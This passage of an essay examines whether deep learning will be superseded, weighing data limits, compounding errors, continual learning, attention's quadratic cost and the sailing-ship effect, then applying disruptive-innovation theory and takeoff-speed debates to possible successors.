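In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public stock of usable human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032. This stock is 20 times the amount of text Meta used to train its smallest Llama 3 model. Under the 2022 scaling formula given earlier, training on 20 times as much text cuts the data-dependent part of the loss by 57%. After that, new human text would bring little further improvement.

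The prediction about supply may well be right, but developers have found other things to train on. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using new text. More importantly, developers now use much of their compute for reinforcement learning, and they can generate more practice tasks for it. The shortage has therefore changed how developers train models without ending deep learning. They could face a similar shortage if they run short of tasks whose answers they can check.

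**Compounding errors.** Yann LeCun, one of deep learning's pioneers, argued in 2023 that models that write one token at a time are doomed. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

(1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 per token, a 1,000-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 10,000-token answer has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

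The arithmetic is right, but the word "irretrievably" carries most of the argument. Models trained by reinforcement learning often notice a mistake and go back, and they can run code or use a proof checker to find others. In October 2026 an internal Claude model found an important new algorithm with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Even at one fatal error per million tokens, the formula would give a single chain of that length less than one chance in a million. (The model may have made many separate attempts, which would make the feat less extreme, but discarding failed attempts is also a way of correcting errors.)

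LeCun was partly right, since Toby Ord found in 2025 that AI agents' success rates do fall roughly exponentially as tasks get longer. But the failure rate has fallen over time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of task that leading models completed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In any case, LeCun's preferred alternative, which predicts events in an abstract internal representation instead of word by word, would not be a successor to deep learning, because developers would still train it by gradient descent.

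**Continual learning.** Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" came up earlier, argues that large language models are a dead end because they don't learn from experience while they work. Part of the evidence comes from experiments that Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained an ordinary network on thousands of image tasks, one after another, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. The network became worse at learning new tasks, as well as forgetting old ones. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers would achieve.

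This is the closest of the four to a real presumptive anomaly. It has experimental support, and it would matter for any AI expected to do a job for months and improve at it. But Dohare and colleagues also offered a remedy, which resets a few little-used units at random during training. They concluded that gradient descent alone isn't enough, but their method still relies on it for nearly all the learning.

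Developers have since mostly worked around the problem by giving models longer inputs and letting them keep notes, which makes it less urgent but doesn't solve it. Sutton's argument would be much stronger if someone demonstrated another learning rule that kept working over thousands of tasks and scaled to large systems.

### Does attention have to be quadratic?

The computation attention requires grows with the square of a text's length. Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde (2022) proved in *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* that, if the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is true, no method can compute attention much faster on all inputs, and that in many cases this holds even for approximations.

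The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most k variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. SETH is the conjecture that no method can keep the exponent a fixed percentage below n as k grows.

The proof connects k-SAT to attention through the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of n rows of zeros and ones, the task is to find a row from each list so that the two never have a 1 in the same position. For example, 100 and 011 qualify, but 100 and 110 don't. The obvious method checks all n² pairs.

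Keles and colleagues recode the lists so that a matching pair gets a higher attention score than any non-matching pair. Attention takes exponentials of its scores, which magnifies the differences. With a million rows, they can scale the scores so that one match outweighs a near miss by a trillion to one. Each row has at most a million near misses, so its total shows whether it has a match. A much faster way to compute attention would therefore solve orthogonal vectors faster, and in turn k-SAT faster than SETH allows.

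In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted SETH. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, for any fixed k, as roughly:

2^(constant × n × log log n / √(log n))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so the saving eventually exceeds any fixed percentage. Keles and colleagues' theorem, that attention is quadratic unless SETH is false, therefore no longer rules anything out.

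But as Fortnow points out, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. A fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a fast method for k-SAT, but the reverse doesn't follow. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reports that the new algorithms are not known to speed up orthogonal vectors, and that the best existing method is only slightly faster than checking every pair.

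The quadratic bound can therefore rest on a weaker assumption, that the orthogonal vectors problem takes nearly quadratic time to solve. Keles and colleagues' reductions start from that problem, so their argument still works without its first link. So do the lower bounds in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025), which also use reductions from orthogonal vectors. Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, state a quadratic bound directly on the weaker assumption, for cases where the number of values describing each token grows with the length of the text.

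The weaker assumption is less safe than it seemed a year ago, because SETH was one of the main reasons for believing it. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, has since removed another reason, which supported the difficulty of orthogonal vectors for rows of moderate length. Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, offers a replacement, also unproved, based on formulas whose conditions get longer as the number of variables grows. OpenAI's guarantee doesn't cover such formulas. Chukhin proved without any assumption that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do much better than checking every pair, at least for fairly long rows, but ordinary computers aren't restricted to such circuits.

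(Many other results that relied on the original, weaker exponential time hypothesis are in better shape. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that these mostly need only slightly smaller exponents if an older hypothesis holds.)

Losing the proof also doesn't provide a faster method. Huang and Chen have one, but its advantage depends on describing each token with few numbers. With 4 numbers per token, the time grows as n^(4/3) instead of n². With 128, a common size in language models, the exponent is about 1.97. For a million tokens, that would make the method about 1.5 times faster before counting its overheads, which would probably cancel the gain.

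Even a secure proof would apply only to attention. Recurrent layers compute something else, and their computation doesn't grow quadratically with the length of the input. Several of the leading open-weight models described earlier already use recurrent layers. If someone found a practical way to compute attention much faster, the transformer would probably last longer, because developers would have less reason to replace its attention layers.

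## The sailing-ship effect

Developers have improved the transformer by mixing attention with recurrent layers, borrowing ideas from designs that might have replaced it. Innovation researchers have long suspected that new technologies often help old ones in this way. In what they call the sailing-ship effect, competition from a new technology makes an old one improve faster. If the effect is common, a technology could look strongest shortly before it is replaced.

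### Where the idea came from

The American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan described the effect in *Inventing the Ship* (1935). He thought the steamship was partly responsible for the sailing ship's finest period, which came just before its end. *The Ascendancy of the Sailing Ship, 1850-1885* (Graham, 1956) dated the great days of sail to 1880–1885, when steamships had been crossing oceans for decades. W. H. Ward named the effect in 1967 and claimed that sailing ships improved more in the 50 years after the steamship appeared than in the previous 300.

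Other writers soon found the same pattern elsewhere. Pearson (2016) lists claims about gas lighting, ice cutting and the alkali industry, along with a 1976 study by Cooper and Schendel of 22 firms in seven industries. In all seven, the old technology reached its highest stage of development after the new one arrived.

Any technology that is still improving when a rival appears will reach its peak afterwards, even if the rival has no influence on it. To show a sailing-ship effect, a historian has to show that improvement sped up and that the rival was the reason.

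### Four reasons for late improvement

An old technology can improve late in its life for at least four reasons, which leave different traces.

| Cause | What happens | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate response | Firms put more effort into the old technology because the new one threatens them | Spending and progress rise after the threat appears, mostly at the threatened firms |
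| Progress that would have come anyway | Engineers carry on as before, or respond to some other pressure | Improvement at a similar rate before the threat, or wherever the other pressure exists |
| Borrowing | Engineers put the newcomer's parts or ideas into the old technology | Gains that disappear when the borrowed part is removed |
| Retreat | The old technology gives up the uses it serves badly | A better average, even if no single use has improved |

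Adner and Snow (2010), in *'Old' Technology Responses to 'New' Technology Threats*, distinguish "racing" strategies, which improve the old technology's performance to fend off the new one, from "retreat" strategies, which move the old technology to a different part of the market. They argue that staying with an old technology can be a sensible choice rather than a management failure. Klein (2009), in *Niche Markets for Obsolete Technologies*, repeats two of their examples. Hospitals kept one-way pagers because the low-powered signals interfere less with medical equipment, and many audio enthusiasts prefer vinyl records to digital music.

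### What the ship records show

Sailing ships were getting faster well before steamships could compete with them. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2017), in *Speed Under Sail, 1750-1830*, used daily logbook entries to compare the speeds of British ships in similar winds. In moderate to strong winds, speeds rose by nearly a third over the period. Stronger hulls let captains set more sail safely, and shipbuilders improved the sails and rigging. *Speed under sail during the early Industrial Revolution* (2018), by the same economists, puts the gain for East India Company ships at about 50%.

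This progress wasn't automatic, since the Dutch East India Company's voyages to Asia became only 10% shorter between 1595 and 1795. But competition from ocean-going steamers can't have been the reason British owners and the Royal Navy wanted faster ships, because those steamers didn't exist yet. Even the clipper *Champion of the Seas*, which averaged 19 knots over a day in 1854, set its record before steamships could carry ordinary cargo economically over long distances.

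Mendonça (2013), in *The “sailing ship effect”*, reviewed the maritime history and the available figures and concluded that merchant sailing ships modernised before the steamship became an effective competitor. Ward's 50-year period began when steamboats still worked mainly on rivers and as ferries and tugs, so it includes a lot of improvement that steam probably didn't cause.

In *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, Howells (2002) re-examined two supposedly classic cases in detail and found the effect in neither. A shorter look at two more cases gave similar results, and Howells concluded that the effect is probably rare. According to Howells, sail and steam mostly served different trades in the 1860s and 1870s, and owners of sailing ships may have been competing with one another rather than with steamships.

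Damásio and Mendonça tested the timing statistically, using the average size of ships in the British merchant fleet. They sorted each year's growth into one of five bands, from very slow to very fast. Then they tested whether the previous year's band for steamships helped predict the current year's band for sailing ships, and vice versa, while allowing for economic growth.

*Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2018) found that from 1814 to 1865 steam had no detectable influence on sail, but sail helped to predict steam, which is roughly the reverse of the sailing-ship effect. *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) found that sail did follow steam from 1865 to 1914. Ordinary linear tests showed no link in either direction in either period.

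The later result supports the effect less strongly than it appears to. The method shows that growth in steamships was informative about growth in sailing ships, but not that faster growth in steamships led to faster growth in sailing ships. The estimate of sail's influence on steam was also fairly large, but too uncertain to be statistically significant, so 50 years of data can't establish that influence ran in only one direction.

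Average ship size is also a flawed measure of improvement. If owners scrapped their small sailing ships as steamers took over the shorter routes, the average would rise because sail was losing trade, even if nobody built a better sailing ship. Shipbuilders could also use the new metal hulls and framing methods for both kinds of ship, so some of the growth may reflect techniques borrowed from steamships or advances that benefited both.

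De Liso, Arima and Filatrella (2023) disagree with Mendonça in *Is the “sailing-ship effect” misnamed?* and report that a new statistical analysis confirms the effect in the original case. The question is still open for the last decades of sail. There is a much stronger case that the improvements before 1860 would have happened without competition from steam.

### The carburettor's last gasp

Carburettors and fuel injection are a clearer case of competing technologies, because they do exactly the same job. In a carburettor, air rushing through a narrow passage sucks in petrol, so the mixture depends largely on the shape of the device. With electronic fuel injection, a computer uses sensor readings to calculate how much petrol to spray in. Electronic fuel injection replaced the carburettor in nearly all new American cars during the 1980s and early 1990s.

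Carburettors improved while fuel injection was replacing them. In *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, Furr and Snow (2012) studied the whole population of the carburettor industry over twenty years and found an unexpected burst of innovative performance, a "last gasp", which they attribute to firms innovating, reallocating resources and recombining technologies. Their *Technology Counteroffensive Strategies*, a study of carburettor makers between 1979 and 1992, found that extending the old product, building hybrids and retreating to niches improved performance and helped many firms survive. These strategies also delayed the switch to fuel injection, but only temporarily.

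Snow had earlier explained last gasps differently. According to the management scholar Rita McGrath, who summarised Snow's January 2008 article in the Harvard Business Review, the old technology improved because it retreated from part of its market and borrowed from the new technology, not because alarmed managers invested urgently in it, as the usual account holds.

An old technology's average performance can rise substantially when a new one replaces it where performance was lowest. Suppose carmakers fit carburettors to 100 models, of which 50 travel 30 miles on a gallon and 50 travel 20, for an average of 25. If the 50 less efficient models switch to fuel injection, the average for cars with carburettors rises to 30, a 20% improvement, although the carburettors haven't changed.

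Some manufacturers did borrow from the newer technology as well. CBS News' *When Does Your Product Need to Die?* gives the example of carburettor makers extending their product's life with technology from electronic fuel injection. In many American cars of the early 1980s, a sensor measured oxygen in the exhaust and a computer adjusted the carburettor's fuel-air mixture accordingly.

Regulation complicates all of these explanations, because carburettor makers would have been under pressure to improve even if nobody had invented fuel injection. The US fuel economy standard for new cars rose from 18 miles per gallon in 1978 to 27.5 in 1985, and emission limits tightened over the same period. The carburettor is therefore good evidence that an old technology can improve quickly while it is being replaced, but weaker evidence that its makers improved it mainly because they feared the new one.

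*The Hybrid Dilemma* (2025) finds something similar for whole cars. In its scenarios, conditions that favour battery cars, such as expensive oil, also speed up the development of combustion engines and slow their loss of the market. Carmakers often try harder to improve combustion engines. They also often borrow from battery cars, and can prolong the transition by putting the borrowed parts into hybrids. This evidence is less direct than the record of an actual replacement, because scenarios depend on their assumptions.

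### Hybrid models and other borrowings in AI

Transformer developers have borrowed a good deal from rival architectures. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi Linear, a language model with three layers of linear attention, which is actually a kind of recurrent layer, for every layer of full attention. Only a quarter of the layers keep a record that grows with the text, so the model needs up to 75% less memory for that record. Moonshot reported that Kimi Linear scored higher than a full-attention model trained in the same way, and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

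Kimi Linear is clearly a case of borrowing and partly a case of retreat. It still uses full attention for looking up individual tokens, which full attention does best, but replaces it for much of the other work. It is less clearly a deliberate response to a threat. Purely recurrent models had attracted a lot of research interest but had not taken much of the market, and long texts took a lot of compute to process whether or not a rival existed.

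DeepSeek improved attention without replacing it. In its V3.2-Exp model of September 2025, a small scoring mechanism that takes little compute picks out 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token, and the full attention calculation uses only those. In a text of 128,000 tokens, that is 1.6% of the text. DeepSeek reported about the same quality as its previous model and cut its prices to developers by more than half. This looks mostly like progress that would have come anyway, because in 2019 researchers were publishing ways to make attention skip most tokens, several years before state-space models became popular.

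Borrowing doesn't always last. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its models in early 2025. It estimated that one of them, M1, needed 25% as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens. That October it went back to full attention for its M2 model, explaining that its hybrids had fallen short on complex reasoning at larger scale. Other developers kept using hybrids, which made up most of the 2026 releases that Tan and colleagues counted.

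All three cases concern the transformer, so they are weak evidence about deep learning as a whole. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, borrows from outside deep learning. It combines language models with evolutionary search, a much older method that generates many versions of a program, keeps the best and varies them again. Google reported that AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that it sped up one important calculation in training Gemini by 23%. But evolutionary search on its own wasn't winning customers from deep learning, and developers used it because it was useful. AlphaEvolve still counts as deep learning because language models write the new versions.

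AI companies certainly feel threatened, but mainly by each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell deep learning, so their race resembles the competition between sailing-ship owners that Howells described. This competition can make deep learning improve very quickly even if no rival technology has appeared.

### What the effect would do to a forecast

Where the effect is real, it can delay replacement considerably. Suppose a rival is 4 points behind the incumbent on some measure and gains 3 points a year, while the incumbent gains 1. The rival catches up in 4 / (3 − 1) = 2 years. If the threat prompts the incumbent's makers to double its yearly gain to 2 points, the rival needs 4 / (3 − 2) = 4 years.

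Someone who watched only the incumbent would see its progress double and might conclude that it had a great future. McGrath warns in a summary that managers of old technologies are very likely to make this mistake during a last gasp. An incumbent's improvement is therefore poor evidence of its long-run prospects when a rival is catching up. It doesn't mean the incumbent will lose either, since Furr and Snow think a last gasp can sometimes defeat the newcomer.

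Improvement in an established technology is evidence of the sailing-ship effect only if a rival is gaining ground. Without that condition, a sceptic could dismiss every advance in deep learning as a sign that it was about to be replaced, and no result could count in its favour. Someone who had reasoned this way after AlexNet would have been wrong for more than a decade.

To find the effect in deep learning, one would first need a method outside it that was taking over some kind of work, perhaps starting in a small niche. Deep learning's progress should then speed up more in that work than elsewhere:

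effect ≈ (change in rate where the rival competes) − (change in rate where it doesn't)

Suppose deep learning's error rate had been falling by 20% a year on all tasks, and after the rival arrives it falls by 40% a year on the contested tasks and 25% on the others. The yearly decline has then increased by 20 percentage points on the contested tasks and 5 on the others. The 5 points are probably general progress, so the estimated effect of the rival is the remaining 15 points a year.

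This comparison could understate the effect, because a training method that a company developed in response to the rival might improve its models on all tasks. It could also exaggerate the effect if companies moved researchers away from the uncontested tasks. Budgets and internal plans would help show whether the response was deliberate.

Borrowing and retreat are easier to check in AI than they were in shipping. Researchers can train the same model with and without a borrowed component, as Moonshot did. They can also test old and new models on the same tasks, including those where customers have switched to the rival, so that giving up the hard cases can't raise the average score.

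## Disruptive innovation and where a successor might first appear

A rival technology may spend years in markets that established firms don't want, as the transistor did in hearing aids. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, built a theory on this pattern in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). In his theory, a disruptive innovation enters where the established technology's strengths matter little, then improves until it takes the main market. If deep learning's successor is disruptive, it won't first appear among the most capable AI systems.

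### Smaller disk drives

Christensen's main evidence came from hard disk drives, which store data on spinning magnetic discs. In the late 1970s makers of mainframe computers used 14-inch discs and wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes. New firms began selling 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40. These were useless in a large mainframe, but they suited minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper. Then even smaller drives arrived. Christensen gives these figures for 1981:

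| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 megabytes | 10 megabytes |
| Time to find data | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

A minicomputer maker cared most about the measures in the first three rows, where the smaller drive was much worse. A desktop computer maker needed an affordable drive that fitted inside the case.

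The small drives then improved faster than customers' needs grew. By Christensen's estimates, the capacity mainframe buyers wanted rose about 15% a year, while the capacity of 8-inch drives rose more than 40%. Suppose a small mainframe needed 100 megabytes in 1980 and the best 8-inch drive held 40. The drive would catch up in:

ln(100 / 40) / ln(1.40 / 1.15) ≈ 4.7 years

Once a small drive held enough, buyers could choose it for its size or price, and extra capacity no longer won many sales.

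The established firms could build small drives. According to Danneels's *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), many had working prototypes but offered them to their existing customers. Control Data sold nearly all its 8-inch drives to mainframe makers, and Seagate sold most of its 3.5-inch drives to desktop makers rather than to the new laptop makers. The managers' choice was sensible because their best customers were asking for more capacity and paying well for it, while the new markets were small and uncertain.

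Of the 17 firms making disk drives in 1976, all except IBM had failed or sold their drive business by 1995. That sounds like strong support for the theory, but 129 other firms entered during the same period and 109 of them failed too. Other researchers also dispute parts of the history. Danneels cites one group who found that only the move to 5.25-inch drives clearly fits the pattern of newcomers winning and incumbents failing, and two studies in which experienced firms were more likely to survive than newcomers. (Those two studies didn't examine who led the market, which was Christensen's main claim.)

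### Low-end, new-market or simply better

Christensen later distinguished two forms of disruption. A low-end disruption starts with the least profitable customers in an existing market, who will accept a worse product if it costs less. Small steel mills, for example, began by making reinforcing bars. A new-market disruption reaches people who previously lacked the money or skill to use such a product.

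A rival that is better from the start is not disruptive in Christensen's sense. Christensen and two co-authors, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), call improvements, including major breakthroughs, "sustaining" if they "enable firms to sell more products to their most profitable customers". Fortune (2015) reports that Christensen refused to call even Uber disruptive, because it had started neither at the low end nor with people who didn't take taxis.

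In AI, a low-end disruption might be a rule-based program that answered routine customer questions almost as well as a language model at a hundredth of the cost. A new-market disruption might be a method that ran on devices without enough power for a neural network. A method that beat the best models at hard mathematics when it first appeared would be a sustaining innovation, and researchers would notice it immediately.

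The theory is also mainly about which firms survive. Danneels points out that the same technology can disrupt one firm and help another. The internet, for example, hurt full-service stockbrokers but suited discount ones. Another technology could replace deep learning, and Google could still lead the market by using it.

### How the theory did when others tested it

In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested 77 examples from Christensen's books. They asked 79 experts, in surveys and interviews, whether each case met four conditions (the number of experts is from Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*). Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the counts.

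| Condition | Cases that met it, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents could have responded but failed to | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered as a result | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

If the four conditions were independent, multiplying their frequencies would give an expected 4 or 5 cases that meet them all. Seven cases did, which is not much more, so the conditions seem barely related, even in examples chosen to illustrate the theory.

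But the test is strict, mainly because of its second condition, that products have overshot what customers need. This condition is also the hardest to judge. A doctor asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs replied, "What would such overshoot look like: too little risk of death?" In AI there is little sign of overshoot among the most demanding users, who give models longer tasks as the models improve. Overshoot is more plausible for simple jobs such as translating a short email, where a cheaper method could win customers without being more capable.

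To spot a disruption, Christensen advised plotting the performance customers want against the performance each technology supplies, and seeing where the lines will cross. Danneels objects that this is easy only in hindsight. Beforehand, someone has to guess both lines, often for a technology with hardly any history, and a product like a car may have a dozen kinds of performance to plot. Christensen also studied only disruptions that succeeded, whereas Danneels mentions one that failed, the Iridium satellite phone.

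Christensen's own forecasts show how hard disruption is to predict. He and Joseph Bower warned drive makers not to neglect 1.8-inch drives, and he and Michael Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-ray imaging. The 1.8-inch drive found a new market in Apple's first iPod but never took over the computer market, and ultrasound stayed in specialised uses. Konno (2026) lists limited predictive power among the standing criticisms of the theory.

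In Digitopoly's *do disruptive technologies really overturn market leadership* (2013), the economist Joshua Gans explains why incumbents wait to adopt disruptive technologies. Most technologies that start out worse than existing ones stay worse, so a firm that adopted them all would waste money, while a newcomer has less to lose by trying one.

Incumbents also have a simpler financial reason to delay. Suppose a new drive would earn $12 million but wipe out $10 million of profit from the old one. A newcomer gains $12 million by launching it, and an incumbent only $2 million. Economists call this loss of old profit cannibalisation. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, used a model of the disk drive industry to measure its effect. An earlier version, Igami (2013), reports that only about half of incumbents ever adopted the next size of drive, and that those that did were about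 two years later than newcomers. Igami estimated demand, production costs and the cost of launching a new drive, then simulated what incumbents would have done if they had ignored the loss of old sales. Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap in innovation between incumbents and newcomers, even though incumbents could innovate more cheaply.

That figure depends on a model in which firms look ahead rationally, so it can't rule out that some managers were just complacent. For AI, it suggests that a company will delay a successor to deep learning if the successor would mainly replace sales the company is sure of keeping. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't be sure of keeping theirs, because customers can move to a competitor within days, so they have less reason to delay than a firm with a secure monopoly.

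### Deep learning's own rise

Deep learning was once the neglected alternative, and cheque reading was one of its first niches. Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs built a neural network that read the amounts on cheques. On a test set of business cheques, it read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected the other 17%. The previous system had read 68% at the same error rate. Banks could use the new system despite its limits because people handled the cheques it rejected. The system went on sale in 1996, and by LeCun's account it was soon reading more than 10% of all cheques in the United States.

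That success didn't spread. By the early 2000s most machine learning researchers preferred other methods, such as support vector machines, which were easier to analyse and often did better on the small datasets of the time.

Speech recognition came next. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported that a deep network cut the share of words misrecognised in telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%. Google was using deep networks for voice search on Android phones by 2012.

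AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest persuaded almost everyone else. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The 2011 winner had an error rate of 25.8%. AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, cut that to 15.3%.

Large companies reacted within months. Google bought the three researchers' new company in March 2013, after an auction in which Microsoft and the Chinese search company Baidu also bid. Facebook hired LeCun that December, and Google bought DeepMind in January 2014.

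The history of neural networks partly fits Christensen's theory. They survived in a narrow use, reading cheques, while most experts dismissed them, and a small team outside the big companies made the breakthrough. But their progress came mainly from video game chips and large collections of labelled data, rather than from step-by-step improvement funded by cheque reading. A person watching the cheque market would therefore have learned little about the 2012 breakthrough. And when deep learning reached the main contest, it was also better by the measure everyone already used.

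The theory does worst on what happened to the incumbents, since Google and Microsoft became leaders in the new technology. Cannibalisation hardly applied. Google could put a neural network inside voice search without giving up a product, and its users needed only to notice fewer mistakes. (Chatbots were more awkward for Google, because they could take queries away from a search engine that sold advertising.)

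Marx, Gans and Hsu (2014), in *Dynamic Commercialization Strategies for Disruptive Technologies*, describe a path closer to what happened. They followed every firm that entered speech recognition from 1952 to 2010, just before deep networks took over. Newcomers with disruptive technologies tended to compete with incumbents first, then license the technology to them or be acquired by them. Once competing had proved that the technology worked, incumbents were willing to pay for it. AlexNet's creators didn't need to compete with incumbents first, because a public contest had already shown that their technology worked. AI has many public tests, so the inventors of a successor could probably do the same.

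### Where a successor could be worse but useful

Some motion sensors already contain small decision trees, chains of yes-or-no questions that can tell walking from running using almost no energy. These have been useful for years without spreading to harder tasks, and nothing suggests that they will. Brain-inspired networks have more potential to do so, but researchers train many of them by gradient descent, and those would still count as deep learning.

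Deep learning is replacing older methods in robotics, even though the field looks like a promising place for a successor to appear. Robots lack billions of examples to learn from for a task like picking up a cup, and their mistakes break things. For a long time the best walking robots relied on hand-written equations of motion and a program that planned a few moments ahead. But Boston Dynamics, whose robots were famous for this approach, has been adding trained networks to them since 2024.

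One of the clearest wins for a rival to deep learning came in learning from little data. In 2015 Brenden Lake and colleagues tested programs on recognising an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once. Their system, which worked out the pen strokes that could have produced the character, had an error rate of 3.3%, compared with 4.5% for people and 8% for the best deep network tested. But the method needed a built-in theory of how people draw, and nobody has extended it to the range of tasks that language models handle.

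A system that kept learning after its release could also start out worse. It might have much less knowledge than a language model on its first day in an office but be more useful after six months, because it had learned how that office worked. Standard tests wouldn't show this improvement, since they measure a model at one moment. This niche seems the most likely of the four to produce a serious rival, because the need is large, employers would pay for it, and current models mostly use notes and long inputs as substitutes for learning.

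### New ventures

Several well-known researchers have started companies because they think language models are not enough. Most of them are moving away from language models but still using deep learning.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found AMI Labs, which is building learned world models, an approach he has long preferred to language models. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London to build systems that learn by trial and error rather than from human writing. Each company raised about $1 billion in 2026.

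Ndea, founded in 2025 by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, is a harder case. It uses neural networks to guide a search for short programs that solve a problem, and hopes to build systems that learn from a few examples, as people do. Unconventional AI, led by the chip entrepreneur Naveen Rao, is trying to replace today's digital chips with hardware whose physics does more of the computing.

VERSES, a much smaller company, has moved furthest from deep learning. Its AXIOM system, published in 2025, represents a scene as a set of objects and uses the rules of probability to update its estimates about them. It adds new parts to its model when a scene contains something unfamiliar. AXIOM learned to play a set of simple video games within 10,000 moves each, without gradient descent.

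| Venture | What it wants to replace | Does it leave deep learning? |
|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Predicting text piece by piece | No |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Learning from human text | No |
| Ndea | Networks that solve problems directly | Possibly, if the search and the programs do most of the work |
| Unconventional AI | Digital chips | No |
| VERSES | Networks trained by gradient descent | Yes |

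Investors have put far more money into companies that keep gradient training than into those that don't. If one of the companies that keep it succeeds, newspapers will probably report that the deep learning era is over, but deep learning will have lasted in the sense used here. AXIOM would be a real successor if it scaled up, though playing simple games is very far from what a language model can do.

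### How fast could a successor take over?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a successor to go from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core that the human brain has and language models lack. Once a new method does anything impressive, he thinks it might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to get it far beyond human ability. Even at the top of that range, 300 people could finish in about five weeks if the work divided neatly. He guesses that one gaming GPU would be enough to train the successor.

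The argument depends on how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look unimpressive for a long time. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, it would already have nearly everything it needed to go much further. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, is a partial precedent. In one run, it went from strong human play to better than any human between hours 15 and 40 of training.

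Critics reply that the first working version of a new method is usually poor. It might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain, so somebody would get useful work from it on a huge cluster more than a year before it could run on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would spread the gains over time. The basic recipe for a language model fits in a 30-page guide, yet today's models took years of work. Go programs as a whole took years to progress from good amateur play to beating champions, even if one training run covered that range in a day.

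Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, makes the more general case for gradual change. He argues that methods that improve faster usually start off worse than the old ones and then overtake them, and that people see them coming. For well-studied computing problems, he guesses that big jumps account for only about 10% of progress. In an online debate, opponents replied that bad cars existed for years but did so little that someone who had invested in horses could easily ignore them until good cars arrived.

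Both sides therefore accept Christensen's starting point, that the newcomer is worse at first, but they disagree about whether the early versions would be useful enough for anyone to notice. Small disk drives had paying customers at every stage, because desktop computers couldn't use the larger ones. An early successor to deep learning might have no such customers. Language models are cheap and can do a bit of almost everything, so they already serve most of the markets where a weak newcomer could begin. This makes Byrnes's long period of obscurity more believable than it would be in most industries.

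The leap from obscurity to superhuman ability is less believable. AlexNet is about the best case for it, since three people with two gaming GPUs overtook the whole field of image recognition after less than a week of training. But that was only one field, and deep learning needed another ten years, thousands of researchers and vastly more computation before ChatGPT appeared.

One of Byrnes's other expectations already looks wrong. In 2025 Byrnes thought language models would remain research tools, like a search engine or PyTorch, and not become researchers, but the Claude model behind the 3-SAT algorithm described earlier worked without human input. If such models can also find and debug a new kind of AI, the work after the first breakthrough could be finished quickly even if it requires far more than 30 person-years.

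Where a successor first appears will depend heavily on how much computation its first good version needs. If it needs a large data centre, today's leading companies are most likely to build it, and outsiders may see signs of it in those companies' spending and products. If a gaming GPU is enough, tens of thousands of people could build it, and the first sign might be a paper that hardly anyone reads. The switching costs of leaving deep learning would then do little to protect it.

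## Sociotechnical transitions

Small disk drives had paying customers at every stage, but a new technology can also survive because somebody protects it from the market. In *Technological transitions as evolutionary reconfiguration processes* (2002), Frank Geels made such protection part of a broader theory of how technology and society change together. Researchers call it the multi-level perspective, and its levels are niches, regimes and landscapes.

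### Niches, regimes and landscapes

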